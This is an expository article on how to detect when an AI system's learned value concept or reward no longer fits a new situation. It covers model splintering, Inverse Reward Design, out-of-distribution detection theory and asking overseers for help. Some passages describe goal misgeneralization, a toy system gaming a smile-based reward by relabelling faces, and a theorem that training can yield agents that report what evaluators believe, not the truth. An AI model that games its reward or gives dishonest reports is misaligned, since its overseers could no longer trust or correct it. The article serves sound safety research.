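# Detecting when a learned value concept no longer applies to the situation at hand

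## What it means for a value concept to stop applying

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to take account of things people value, such as road safety or a customer's consent. Nobody knows how to write such values down completely as a program, so developers let the system learn them. People label cases, rank pairs of outputs or demonstrate the behaviour they want, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its judgements agree with theirs. The system learns a value concept, which is a feature, category or reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) that it uses to judge what is good, bad or permitted. Such a concept can work well for a long time and then no longer apply in a new case. The difficulty is noticing this, preferably before the system acts.

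The examples a system learns from are always narrower than what people had in mind. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a system learns from. The proxy has two parts, a loss function that scores mistakes and a choice of data. In their simplest illustration, which concerns the data, a cow detector that has learned from photographs of cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and then fail on a cow standing on sand. A system's training distribution is the range and frequency of the cases it learned from, and an input unlike those cases is out-of-distribution (OOD). Testing the detector on more cows in fields would not expose the fault, because detecting grass is enough to pass that test.

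The gap between a proxy and the value it stands for can also go unnoticed when the cases that expose it are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two driving models that learn by imitating people. One predicts ordinary driving on wide roads a little better, while the other copes far better with rare hazards. Hazards contribute so little to the average that the first model can get the better training score and still be catastrophically worse at driving safely. More data of the same kind or a better optimizer would not help, because the failure can persist even in a model that fits its proxy as well as possible.

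### Several concepts that fit the same examples

A hypothesis is a candidate for the intended concept or reward that fits the training data. The cow detector had at least two, "there is a cow" and "there is grass". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) generalizes the point with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The condition can be anything that holds throughout training and stops holding at deployment. Every training example of a safe response is then also an example of a saferous one, so the same training could equally well have taught the system to be saferous.

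Saferous is contrived, and a learner biased toward simple rules would pass it over. But that bias causes problems of its own. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that has to separate photographs of wolves on snow from photographs of foxes on grass. The simplest difference between the two sets is the background color, so the classifier may well learn to tell white from green and learn nothing about wolves.

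Agents that pursue goals run the same risk. In the platform game CoinRun, the training levels always put the coin at the right-hand end. When researchers moved it, as Franklin and colleagues recount, the agents tended to ignore the coin and run to the right. This is called goal misgeneralization, when an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a way to measure when to expect it. A level is distinguishing if the true goal and its stand-in differ there by more than a set amount. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The shift is worrying when α is close to zero and β is close to one, because the two goals then rarely differ much in training but almost always do in deployment.

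### Bleggs and rubes

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong named this kind of breakdown "model splintering" in *Generalised models*, a short series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. He explained it with two kinds of imaginary object borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bleggs are blue, egg-shaped and furred, while rubes are red, cubic and smooth. A supervisor labels a heap of them for a sorting machine, and every object in the heap has all three properties of its kind. A machine that sorts by colour will therefore sort the heap exactly as one that sorts by shape or texture would, and the labels are consistent with all three rules.

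Then a red, furred cube turns up. By colour and shape it is a rube, by texture a blegg. The old labels are all still correct, but the concept behind them has stopped giving one answer. That is splintering in its informal sense: features that went together in training come apart, and a concept that leaned on their going together no longer settles the case. (Turning this into a definition takes some care about which rival rules deserve attention.)

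Learning more about the world does not always split a concept. Suppose the machine gets a better camera and finds that some rubes are really reddish-purple. As long as those objects are also smooth cubes, all sensible versions of the old rule still agree. But suppose the machine learns what is inside the objects. In Armstrong's story, all the rubes in training contain palladium and all the bleggs contain vanadium, but the wider world has many rubes that contain vanadium and look like any other rube from the outside. The concept then splits along a feature that neither the supervisor nor the machine had ever considered.

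Ordinary words behave in much the same way, because most of them stand for sets of features that usually occur together. Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, make an exception only for concepts that can be defined mathematically. They use death as an example. For a long time, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain occurred together, so people could define death by the heart, which was easy to check. Heart transplants separated the first feature from the other two. A police system that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues use the term "value splintering" when a goal, a preference or a reward function breaks down in this way.

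A system's own actions can also separate features that occurred together in training. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Armstrong described a toy system that learns its reward from pictures of faces. The smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and the others have "sad". Later the system becomes able to change the text on the pictures it produces. It can then produce glum faces with "happy" written on them, so it now matters whether the reward was for the smile or the word.

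### Four situations to keep apart

A concept can still apply to an unfamiliar input. Armstrong's example in the interview is a car in a new colour. It is still a car, so the colour alone is no reason for a system to halt.

A value concept can stop applying to inputs that still look familiar when properties that occurred together in training separate. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) describes a hypothetical system trained to be transparent, which at the time meant explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. These explanations look just like the ones people approved. In the training examples, clear explanations were also faithful, so the examples give no basis for choosing between the two properties.

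Sometimes an AI's learned concept fails in a situation that people can still judge easily. A classifier that learned to tell wolves from foxes by whether the background is white or green will call a wolf on grass a fox. Anyone who looks at the picture can correct the error, and a few labelled pictures of wolves on grass would do much to repair the concept.

Sometimes people don't know whether a concept applies either. Armstrong asks whether a being without continuity of experience or a sense of identity could be happy. He thinks the question has no existing answer, and that people would have to choose what to mean by "happy". A person asked about such a case may therefore answer confidently without a firm basis, a problem that studies of human judgement bear on directly.

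These descriptions address two questions, how the input looks and who can settle the case, so they can overlap. The misleading explanation, for example, looks familiar, and people who could check it against the system's workings might have no trouble saying what is wrong with it.

Statisticians have terms for the first of the two questions. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change between training and use in P(x), the distribution of inputs x, while P(y|x), the distribution of the right answer y given the input, stays the same. The repainted car is an example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines concept shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same.

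Under the second definition, a change can be undetectable from the inputs alone. If the inputs have exactly the same distribution as before, any score computed only from them does too, so it will raise flags no more often after the change than it did in training. Real changes seldom leave the inputs exactly as they were. A new operating environment can alter both the inputs and the right answers, and such a score may then detect the change in the inputs. But the right answers may also change when the inputs don't, and the score would miss that.

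### Is splintering just another word for being out of distribution?

Armstrong's post tied splintering closely to out-of-distribution behaviour, and a commenter objected. A classifier trained only on photographs of black cats and white dogs learns to tell them apart by colour. A white cat is out of distribution for this classifier, but the classifier still uses the same features as before. On this view, a system can go out of distribution without changing internally, whereas splintering happens when a learning system revises its own model of the world.

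Armstrong replied by asking why the difference mattered, since what helps in one situation might help in the other. The commenter answered that the two dangers are prevented differently. To prevent the first, developers would improve the system's surroundings or teach it to notice when they change. To prevent the second, they would add safeguards to the learning procedure. The commenter granted that once the damage is done, the remedies look much alike and include switching the system off. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent could do for itself if it suspected trouble while still running. He also thought of detection as a matter of degree. In the later interview, he put the repainted car and a complete change of world view at two ends of one continuum. Franklin and colleagues describe model splintering as a variation of OOD behaviour.

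Spizzirri has since revived the objection on philosophical grounds. Spizzirri argues that distribution shift is a statistical problem that retraining can in principle correct, but that when "transparency" or "consent" forks, the categories themselves change meaning. New preference data will then not help, because people express it in the old vocabulary. This last claim seems too strong, since people who have noticed that a clear explanation can be unfaithful can start labelling explanations for faithfulness, at least where they have some way to check. The example does show that the statistics of the text may give them no reason to look.

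This disagreement is partly about what "splintering" means. If it means a revision of the system's own model, the white cat is not a case of it. If it means that features which used to go together no longer do, the white cat is a clear case, whether the world or the model changed. The wider meaning suits detection better because the person who has to deal with the white cat faces the same ambiguity either way. Still, the commenter was right to distinguish splintering from unfamiliarity, since the repainted car is unfamiliar without any splintering and the misleading explanation is a case of splintering in a familiar situation.

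The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) also varies somewhat in meaning. Farquhar and Gal distinguish four meanings in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* and warn that researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data when that progress holds only in limited cases.

### The terms of detection

A detector is any procedure that flags cases where the concept may have broken down. It can fail to flag a breakdown, which is a miss, or flag a case where the concept still applies, which is a false alarm. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows how both errors arise when a detector looks for unfamiliar inputs but its users care about wrong answers. Such a detector rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly and lets through ordinary-looking ones that the model gets wrong.

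Most detectors compute a number for each case and raise a flag when it exceeds a threshold. Where to set that threshold is rarely obvious. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the photographs were already unlike the training data, but the classifier still got most of them right. The photographs became less familiar gradually, with no natural cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar.

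Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three cases where a concept has broken down, and 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four cases where it still applies. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two breakdowns, misses the one at 0.4 and raises a false alarm over the sound case at 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm but not the miss, while lowering it to 0.35 catches all three breakdowns but keeps the false alarm. No threshold prevents both errors, because the sound case at 0.6 scores higher than the breakdown at 0.4.

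Researchers commonly compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require agreeing on a threshold first. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half. The invented example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the bad case ranks higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't account for how common bad cases are. If one case in a thousand is bad, a detector that catches it and also flags 5% of the good cases produces about fifty false alarms for each correct one, yet its AUROC can still be excellent. For rare events, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) therefore recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of flags that are correct.

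Uncertainty can also be epistemic or irreducible. More data or an answer from a person could remove epistemic uncertainty. If the factory wants rubes for their palladium and nobody has told the machine, one question settles what to do with the furred cube. Irreducible uncertainty remains however much anyone learns, as with the next toss of a fair coin. For the machine, uncertainty about a value that people have never worked out for the new case behaves the same way, because there is no existing preference to discover. Armstrong distinguishes this from a preference that people hold but have described in too little detail. More feedback fills in the missing detail, but where no preference exists, somebody has to make a decision.

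Detectors use four kinds of signal to tell when a value concept has stopped applying. A novelty score measures how unlike the training data an input is. A disagreement signal appears when hypotheses that agreed throughout training give different answers, as the rules for colour and texture do on the red, furred cube. A system's uncertainty about its own answer can trigger a clarification query, which is a question to a human overseer before the system acts. Finally, researchers can look inside the model for the features that its answers normally depend on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes this for aircraft, where a camera image may look valid and produce a confident output even though those features are missing.

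## A formal account of when a learned reward splits

A person can see immediately that the red, furred cube is a problem, but a machine needs a definition of splintering that a program can check for any reward and any change in the machine's knowledge. Armstrong based his definition on a very loose idea of a model so that it would cover systems that start with an incomplete picture of the world and improve it.

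Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features. E is a set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that the model covers. Q is a probability distribution over E, which makes it possible to infer some features from others. In a model of an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E covers ordinary conditions, and Q encodes the law that determines any one of these features from the other three.

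A model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} refines M if it covers everything M covered and predicts at least as well. A map q sends environments in M* to their counterparts in M, often by dropping information. If the sorting machine used to record only colour and texture and now records shape too, q sends "red, smooth cube" to "red, smooth". Some environments in M* have no counterpart in M, so q is defined only on a part of E*, written E*₀. The red, furred cube lies outside E*₀ because M contained no red, furred objects.

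Now let R be a reward on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new model that satisfies

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

The equation requires R* to give each old case its old score, however the new model describes that case. It does not constrain R* outside E*₀. Armstrong's companion post, *technical model refinement formalism*, defines a refinement as splintering R if R has no unique natural refactoring. For detection, the most important case is when R has several natural refactorings that score the same situation differently.

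This definition applies both to the white cat and to the contents of the rubes. In the companion post, refinement includes both moving a model with the same features into a wider range of environments and giving it new features.

### The rubes in numbers

Suppose the machine records a fourth feature, whether an object glows in the dark. Bleggs glow and rubes don't. Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen kinds of object, and the training data contained only two of them. The old reward is 1 for a rube and 0 for a blegg.

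Counting red objects or counting smooth ones reproduces those scores. So does a rule that adds 1 for a cube, 0.5 for smooth, and 0.5 for dark, then subtracts 1 for red. It gives an ordinary rube 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and an ordinary blegg 0. Any weights on the four features work if they add up to 1, so there are infinitely many such rules.

| Object | Red | Smooth | Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red | Spread |
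|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The alarm is the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest. The average would not work as an alarm, because the three scores for the red egg average 0, the same as for an ordinary blegg, and a machine that used only the average would treat the two alike. The machine also needs more than one rule. Ordinary training produces only one, so some algorithms deliberately train several that disagree.

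The alarm can also fail when the machine can't observe every feature. Armstrong considers a machine that sometimes sees only an object's colour. Even the strange rule still works here, because the machine can use Q to infer that a red object is also a smooth, dark cube, which scores 1. But suppose red, furred cubes have become common and are still impossible under Q. When the machine sees only that one of these cubes is red, it infers the other features wrongly and all three rules return 1, so the spread is zero even though the concept has splintered.

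### Turning disagreement into an alarm

A later post by Armstrong, *reward splintering for ai design*, proposes a single number for the amount of splintering. Each candidate reward r first gets a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d measures how far r is from the labelled rewards and c measures how complex r is. Let m(r) be the best expected score the system could achieve if it pursued r alone. The measure of splintering is

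∑ f(r) m(r) − m(∑ f(r) r).

The first term adds up the value the system could achieve on each candidate by pursuing it separately. The second is the highest value that a single course of action can achieve on their weighted mixture. The system raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold, which the post does not specify.

Suppose "red" and "smooth" each have weight 0.5, and the machine must make either a red, furred cube or a blue, smooth egg. Each rule can reach 1 when pursued separately, so the first term is 1. Either object scores 0.5 on the mixture, so the difference is 0.5. If the machine can also make an ordinary rube, which is red and smooth, the mixture reaches 1 and the difference falls to zero. The difference therefore measures whether the system has to choose between the candidate rewards. A sorting machine classifying a furred cube already on the belt would still need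 the spread.

The same post gives an example closer to human values. A system earns reward when people click a button to report that they are happy with an interaction. It then learns that the people who click also tend to smile. The reward might now be for clicks or for smiles, but the system has no practical reason to distinguish them while they occur together. A conflict arises once smiling people leave without clicking, or bored people click at random.

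Conflicts can also arise between features that never occurred together in training. Armstrong imagines a system that is both a social worker and a police officer. Some of its training cases reward it for making people happy and others for enforcing the law, but none involves both, so it has no rule for combining the two when a new case does. More knowledge could help, since the system might discover that its programmers approve of both and treat approval as the more general reward.

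### Why the rules have to be natural

Without the word "natural", every new case would splinter every reward. If o is one more ordinary rube, "count the red objects" gives it a score of 1 and "count the red objects except o" gives it 0, though both rules match every training label. Armstrong notes that running the training environment for a few extra seconds would be enough to cause the same problem.

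The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about induction with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Until that date, every green emerald anyone has examined is also grue. "Saferous" has the same structure. People dismiss such concepts easily, but a program needs a criterion for doing so.

Armstrong's criterion is that a natural refactoring should be simple to express in the features of the new model. He suggests that this might mean algorithmic simplicity, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the rule, but he leaves this open, along with how large a difference between two rules should count as disagreement. Simplicity also depends on the choice of features, and Armstrong remarks that it matters a great deal whether a new feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard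 temperatures". A rule that holds only at standard temperatures is very short when written with the second feature, because the divergence is zero, but with the first it has to specify a temperature.

In the numerical version, this choice affects c(r). If the exception for o adds 5 to a rule's complexity, the rule's weight is multiplied by exp(−5), which reduces it to about 0.7% of what it was. If another way of writing rules adds only 1 for the exception, the weight falls to about 37%. The second system could therefore raise an alarm where the first would not, even with the same labels and objects.

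The simpler rule can also be wrong. A reader of Armstrong's post imagined that the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The machine should leave those two alone, so the correct rule has an exception that looks arbitrary. A machine that rules out such exceptions in advance will find no disagreement and sort the exhibits with everything else. A strict standard of naturalness therefore reduces false alarms but causes some misses.

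### Comparing with the training environment

When a system refines its model many times, comparing each version only with the one before can miss a split in its reward, as Armstrong shows. Suppose that in training all the red objects are cubes and all the blue ones are eggs, and that the system records only colour. It then moves into a wider world where colour and shape are independent, still recording only colour. The natural extension of its reward is to keep counting red objects. When it later starts recording shape, it has already been counting red objects of every shape, so the natural extension is again to count red objects.

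Neither step triggers a warning, but comparing the final model directly with training makes the ambiguity obvious, because the original labels fit "cube" as well as they fit "red". The intermediate step settled the question by accident, because the system lacked one feature at the time. Formally, two refactorings in sequence always form a refactoring, but the result may not be natural even if both steps are. Armstrong therefore wants the system to check for splintering from the training environment each time.

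In practice, this requires the system to keep its training cases in enough detail to check them later for features it did not know about when it first saw them. In the story about palladium and vanadium, it would need to find out what the original rubes contained, and a list of only their colours and labels would not include that information.

### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed a similar idea for robots in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), three years before Armstrong's post. In their example, a designer named Alice expects her robot to travel over grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. The robot then comes across lava. Alice never thought about lava, so whatever her reward implies about it is arbitrary, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into it.

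The proposal is to treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she wanted. She presumably chose it because it produced good behaviour in the places she had in mind, so it is informative about those places and perhaps about nowhere else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a reward to be a weighted sum of features, w·φ. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, and let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature on the robot's path when it follows w̃ in training. The probability that the true weights are w is then

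P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) / Z(w).

The exponential is large when Alice's reward produced behaviour that scores well under w. β measures how reliable a designer the robot assumes Alice to be, and P(w) is the probability of w before any evidence. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards Alice might have written. Without it, the formula would favour any w that gives high scores to all behaviour, even though such a w doesn't explain why Alice chose this reward over another.

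The lava weight multiplies the amount of lava on the robot's path. Training contains no lava, so that amount is zero for Alice's reward and for every alternative she might have written. The weight therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot stays exactly as uncertain about the lava weight, even as its estimate of the grass weight improves.

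Calculating Z(w) exactly is infeasible because it requires solving a planning problem for every possible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some of these rewards or have the robot behave as though it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that Alice's reward produces in training.

The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the path whose worst score across the sampled rewards is highest, which can lead to a different choice than maximizing the average. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score. A direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 8 steps and avoids it. If three sampled rewards give lava +5, 0 and −10, the direct route scores −1, −6 and −16. Its average is about −7.7, which beats the detour's −8, so a robot that maximizes the average crosses the lava. A robot that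 compares worst cases takes the detour, because −8 is better than −16.

The result of worst-case planning depends on where zero is. Adding a constant to all the features changes nothing for a robot that maximizes average reward, but it can change which path looks safest in the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to pick a reference point. The average behaviour in training worked best of those they tried, probably because the test maps were still much like the training maps.

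The tests took place in Lavaland, a small simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used the inference entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. In a second test, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but in the new maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot headed for a target that both sensors recognized. These results are encouraging, but the worlds were very simple, and the designer's mistakes came from a formula rather than from human designers.

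Armstrong regards his approach as nearly the same as Inverse Reward Design, differing in emphasis. Inverse Reward Design deals with an unknown reward over known features, while he considers a known reward over features that may split. In both, the sign of trouble is that contradictory rewards fit the same evidence.

### When no hypothesis contains the feature that matters

Both accounts detect a problem by comparing hypotheses, so they work only if the hypotheses can represent the difference. In the easier Lavaland tests, the robot had a feature for lava from the start, and only the feature's weight was uncertain. A harder version removed that feature. Each terrain instead produced a vector of 50 numbers drawn from its own distribution, and a linear regression on 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target took the place of Alice's reward. The results were about as good as before. Lava produced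 different numbers from the other terrains, so some weightings that fit the training data penalized it even though no one had named it.

Results were much worse in another version, where Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target, so a lava square might well be labelled a target. The robot's hypotheses were weighted sums of the raw numbers, and these sums had to reproduce behaviour based on the classifier's labels while also representing the uncertainty about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if the robot perceived terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent the true reward well. The calculation would still assign a probability to each hypothesis, even though every hypothesis would be wrong.

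Armstrong's definition has the same limit, though he gives the system a way past it. Until the machine can tell what is inside a rube, every rule gives a vanadium-filled one a score of 1, so the spread is zero. Once the machine learns about the contents and re-examines the training objects, it can detect the split, but nothing it did with vanadium rubes before then triggered a warning. Armstrong complains that a Bayesian account can always add the missing feature afterwards, when the difficulty was finding that feature. His complaint seems to apply to his own detector too, at least until the refinement happens.

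Allowing more hypotheses helps only up to a point. Inverse Reward Design excludes grue-like rewards by considering only weighted sums of a fixed list of features, so it may also exclude the true reward. Armstrong's approach lets the system invent features, but it requires a measure of simplicity to exclude the grue-like rewards that invented features make possible. Mathematical guarantees for detectors often assume that the truth is already among the hypotheses.

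More evidence from the designer can narrow the possibilities. It would also help with false alarms, since a robot that plans for the worst case avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer writes separately for several environments. If one of those environments contains lava, the designer's reward for it helps constrain the weight on lava. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot asks the designer to compare reward functions chosen to make the answers as informative as possible. This method did substantially better than the original inverse reward design method in test environments, and it could infer non-linear rewards from questions about linear ones. But the robot chooses its questions based on where its current hypotheses disagree, so it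 has no reason to ask about a feature missing from all of them.

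## What can be proved about detecting and asking

The owner of the sorting machine would like a guarantee that it will notice an unfamiliar object, or at least ask before making a serious mistake. Researchers have proved both kinds of guarantee, but only under strong assumptions, and they have also proved that some of these assumptions are unavoidable.

### Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is learnable in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense. A problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, will very probably come close to the lowest error that its class of rules allows.

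The training data contains labelled examples of some known classes and nothing else. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from a different distribution, and the learner knows neither the share nor the distribution. A rule h has to sort the familiar inputs into their classes and flag the others. If R_in(h) is its average loss on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its average loss on unfamiliar ones, its overall loss is

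R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

The algorithm must approach the lowest possible loss in every situation within some range, and the results depend on how wide that range is. Fang and colleagues first prove a necessary condition:

inf R_α(h) = (1 − α) inf R_in(h) + α inf R_out(h), for every α from 0 up to 1.

Here inf means the lowest loss that any rule in the class can reach or approach. The right-hand side allows one rule for familiar inputs and another for unfamiliar ones, so the equation requires a single rule to do as well as the two together. The training data contains no information about α, so the algorithm can't adapt its rule to α, and the rule's loss plotted against α is a straight line. If that loss approaches the lowest possible loss for every α, the lowest possible loss must also be a straight line, as the equation states.

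The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. The proof needs only one input x, which some rule in the class accepts and another flags. Suppose all inputs, familiar and unfamiliar, look like x. A rule that accepts x makes no errors on familiar inputs, and a rule that flags x makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. No single rule can do both. If every error has a loss of 1, accepting x gives an expected loss of α and flagging it gives 1 − α, so the left-hand side is above zero whenever both kinds of input occur. The program should accept x if 10% of inputs are unfamiliar and flag it if 90% are, yet its training data is identical in the two cases. Therefore, no algorithm can learn OOD detection across all possible situations unless all its rules flag exactly the same inputs.

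Ruling out such overlap doesn't solve the problem on its own. A class of rules has finite VC dimension if there is a limit to how many inputs it can divide into "accept" and "flag" in every possible way. This limit normally makes learning possible in ordinary classification, but it can make learning impossible in OOD detection, because a large enough set of inputs will have some division into familiar and unfamiliar that no rule in the class can reproduce. Fang and colleagues use such a division to show that the necessary condition fails, assuming that there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept and that every input is flagged by at least one rule. They prove similar impossibility results for detectors judged by AUROC, so avoiding a fixed threshold doesn't help.

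Detection can be learned in narrower ranges of situations. If the number of possible inputs is finite and familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, a large enough neural network can learn it. If the familiar data can come from only finitely many distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each of these distributions has a rule that is nearly the best both for its familiar data and for every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated by a minimum distance in a closed and bounded space, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds with enough data, provided the familiar classes are learnable.

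This distance is plausible between handwritten digits and colour photographs, but less so between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both contain small photographs with similar content. Fang and colleagues leave the theory of such close cases open and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Their impossibility results concern the worst case, so a detector may still do well in a particular setting even if no theorem guarantees it.

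### Asking the system itself

A capable system may know more about a new case than its overseers do, so they could ask it whether the concept still applies. This works only if training can make the system answer honestly about things the overseers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can do this.

They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. For example, a football referee who trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time gives an honest but false answer when the linesman is wrong. But they prove that, in suitable environments, honest answers are also true once a system is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train for honesty.

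People can reward only what they can evaluate. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system trained on an engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. Even if all the labels are right, the system may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

A lemma generalises this. Training is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. CoinRun's training levels were ambiguous between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. Suppose the two goals require very different behaviour in a new situation, and the training procedure might produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. Then the procedure might produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal optimally everywhere, because that agent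 also behaves optimally for the right goal throughout training. In the new situation, the agent will do very badly by the right goal.

The impossibility theorem applies this lemma to honesty. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every agent that maximizes its reward will be dishonest. For example, an engineer who always overlooks the same kind of bug rewards the system for overlooking it too.

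The theorem rules out certainty that the trained agent is honest, but it doesn't estimate how likely a dishonest agent is. It also assumes that the training procedure has no bias between agents that do equally well in training, whereas real procedures often favour some solutions over others. A procedure could therefore reliably favour honest agents, but its developers would need evidence of this beyond the agent's behaviour in training. One possible source is feedback based on the model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work.

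### Saying "I don't know"

A learner can avoid guessing if it is allowed to decline to answer. Li, Littman and Walsh formalized this idea in 2008 as KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", which it can do only a limited number of times. After each "I don't know", it sees the right answer.

The simplest method lists all the candidate rules and answers only when they agree. Suppose the sorting machine has four rules for recognizing a rube: "red", "cube", "smooth", and "dark" (not glowing). The supervisor cares about shape, so "cube" is correct. In the table, 1 means that a rule classifies the object as a rube, and a dash marks a rule the machine has already discarded.

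| Object | Red | Cube | Smooth | Dark | Supervisor's answer | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Rube | Red, cube, dark |
| Red, smooth, glowing cube | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | Rube | Red, cube |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | – | – | Rube | Cube |

The machine asks about all three objects and never needs to ask again. It can't need more than three questions, whatever order the objects arrive in, because it asks only when the remaining rules disagree. Each answer therefore eliminates at least one rule, and the correct rule always survives. The machine never gives a wrong answer, because it answers only when the remaining rules, which include the correct one, all agree. If the first object is a blue, furred, glowing cube, one question is enough, because only the rule "cube" classifies it as a rube and the supervisor's answer eliminates the other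 three.

For N deterministic rules, the same argument gives a limit of N − 1 questions, which is 3 for four rules but 999,999 for a million. Grue-like rules are especially troublesome. If the machine also considers "red, except for this one object" for every object it might meet, each new red object makes one of these rules disagree with "red", and the machine has to ask about it. A KWIK learner that uses this method therefore needs a restricted list of rules, just as Armstrong's definition needed a standard of naturalness.

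### Asking a mentor before it is too late

An agent can't learn by trial and error to avoid mistakes that are impossible to undo. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that, at each of T steps, either acts on its own or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through all T steps safely. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows.

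To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and m(x) is the action the mentor would take there. Using the mentor's action from another situation x′ therefore changes that chance by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

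This assumption alone is not enough. If the share of steps with questions goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. In the proof, the possible situations form a line divided into many sections. Each section has its own safe action, and nothing learned in one helps in another. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, an agent that asks 100 times has to guess in at least 99% of the sections and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but there are roughly half a million of them, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about four in a million.

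The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible. Finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated, but inputs chosen by an adversary require a stricter condition. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. It also asks whenever the mentor has not already recommended the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each. This check is a novelty score that triggers a clarification query, so the theorem gives conditions under which that combination is provably safe.

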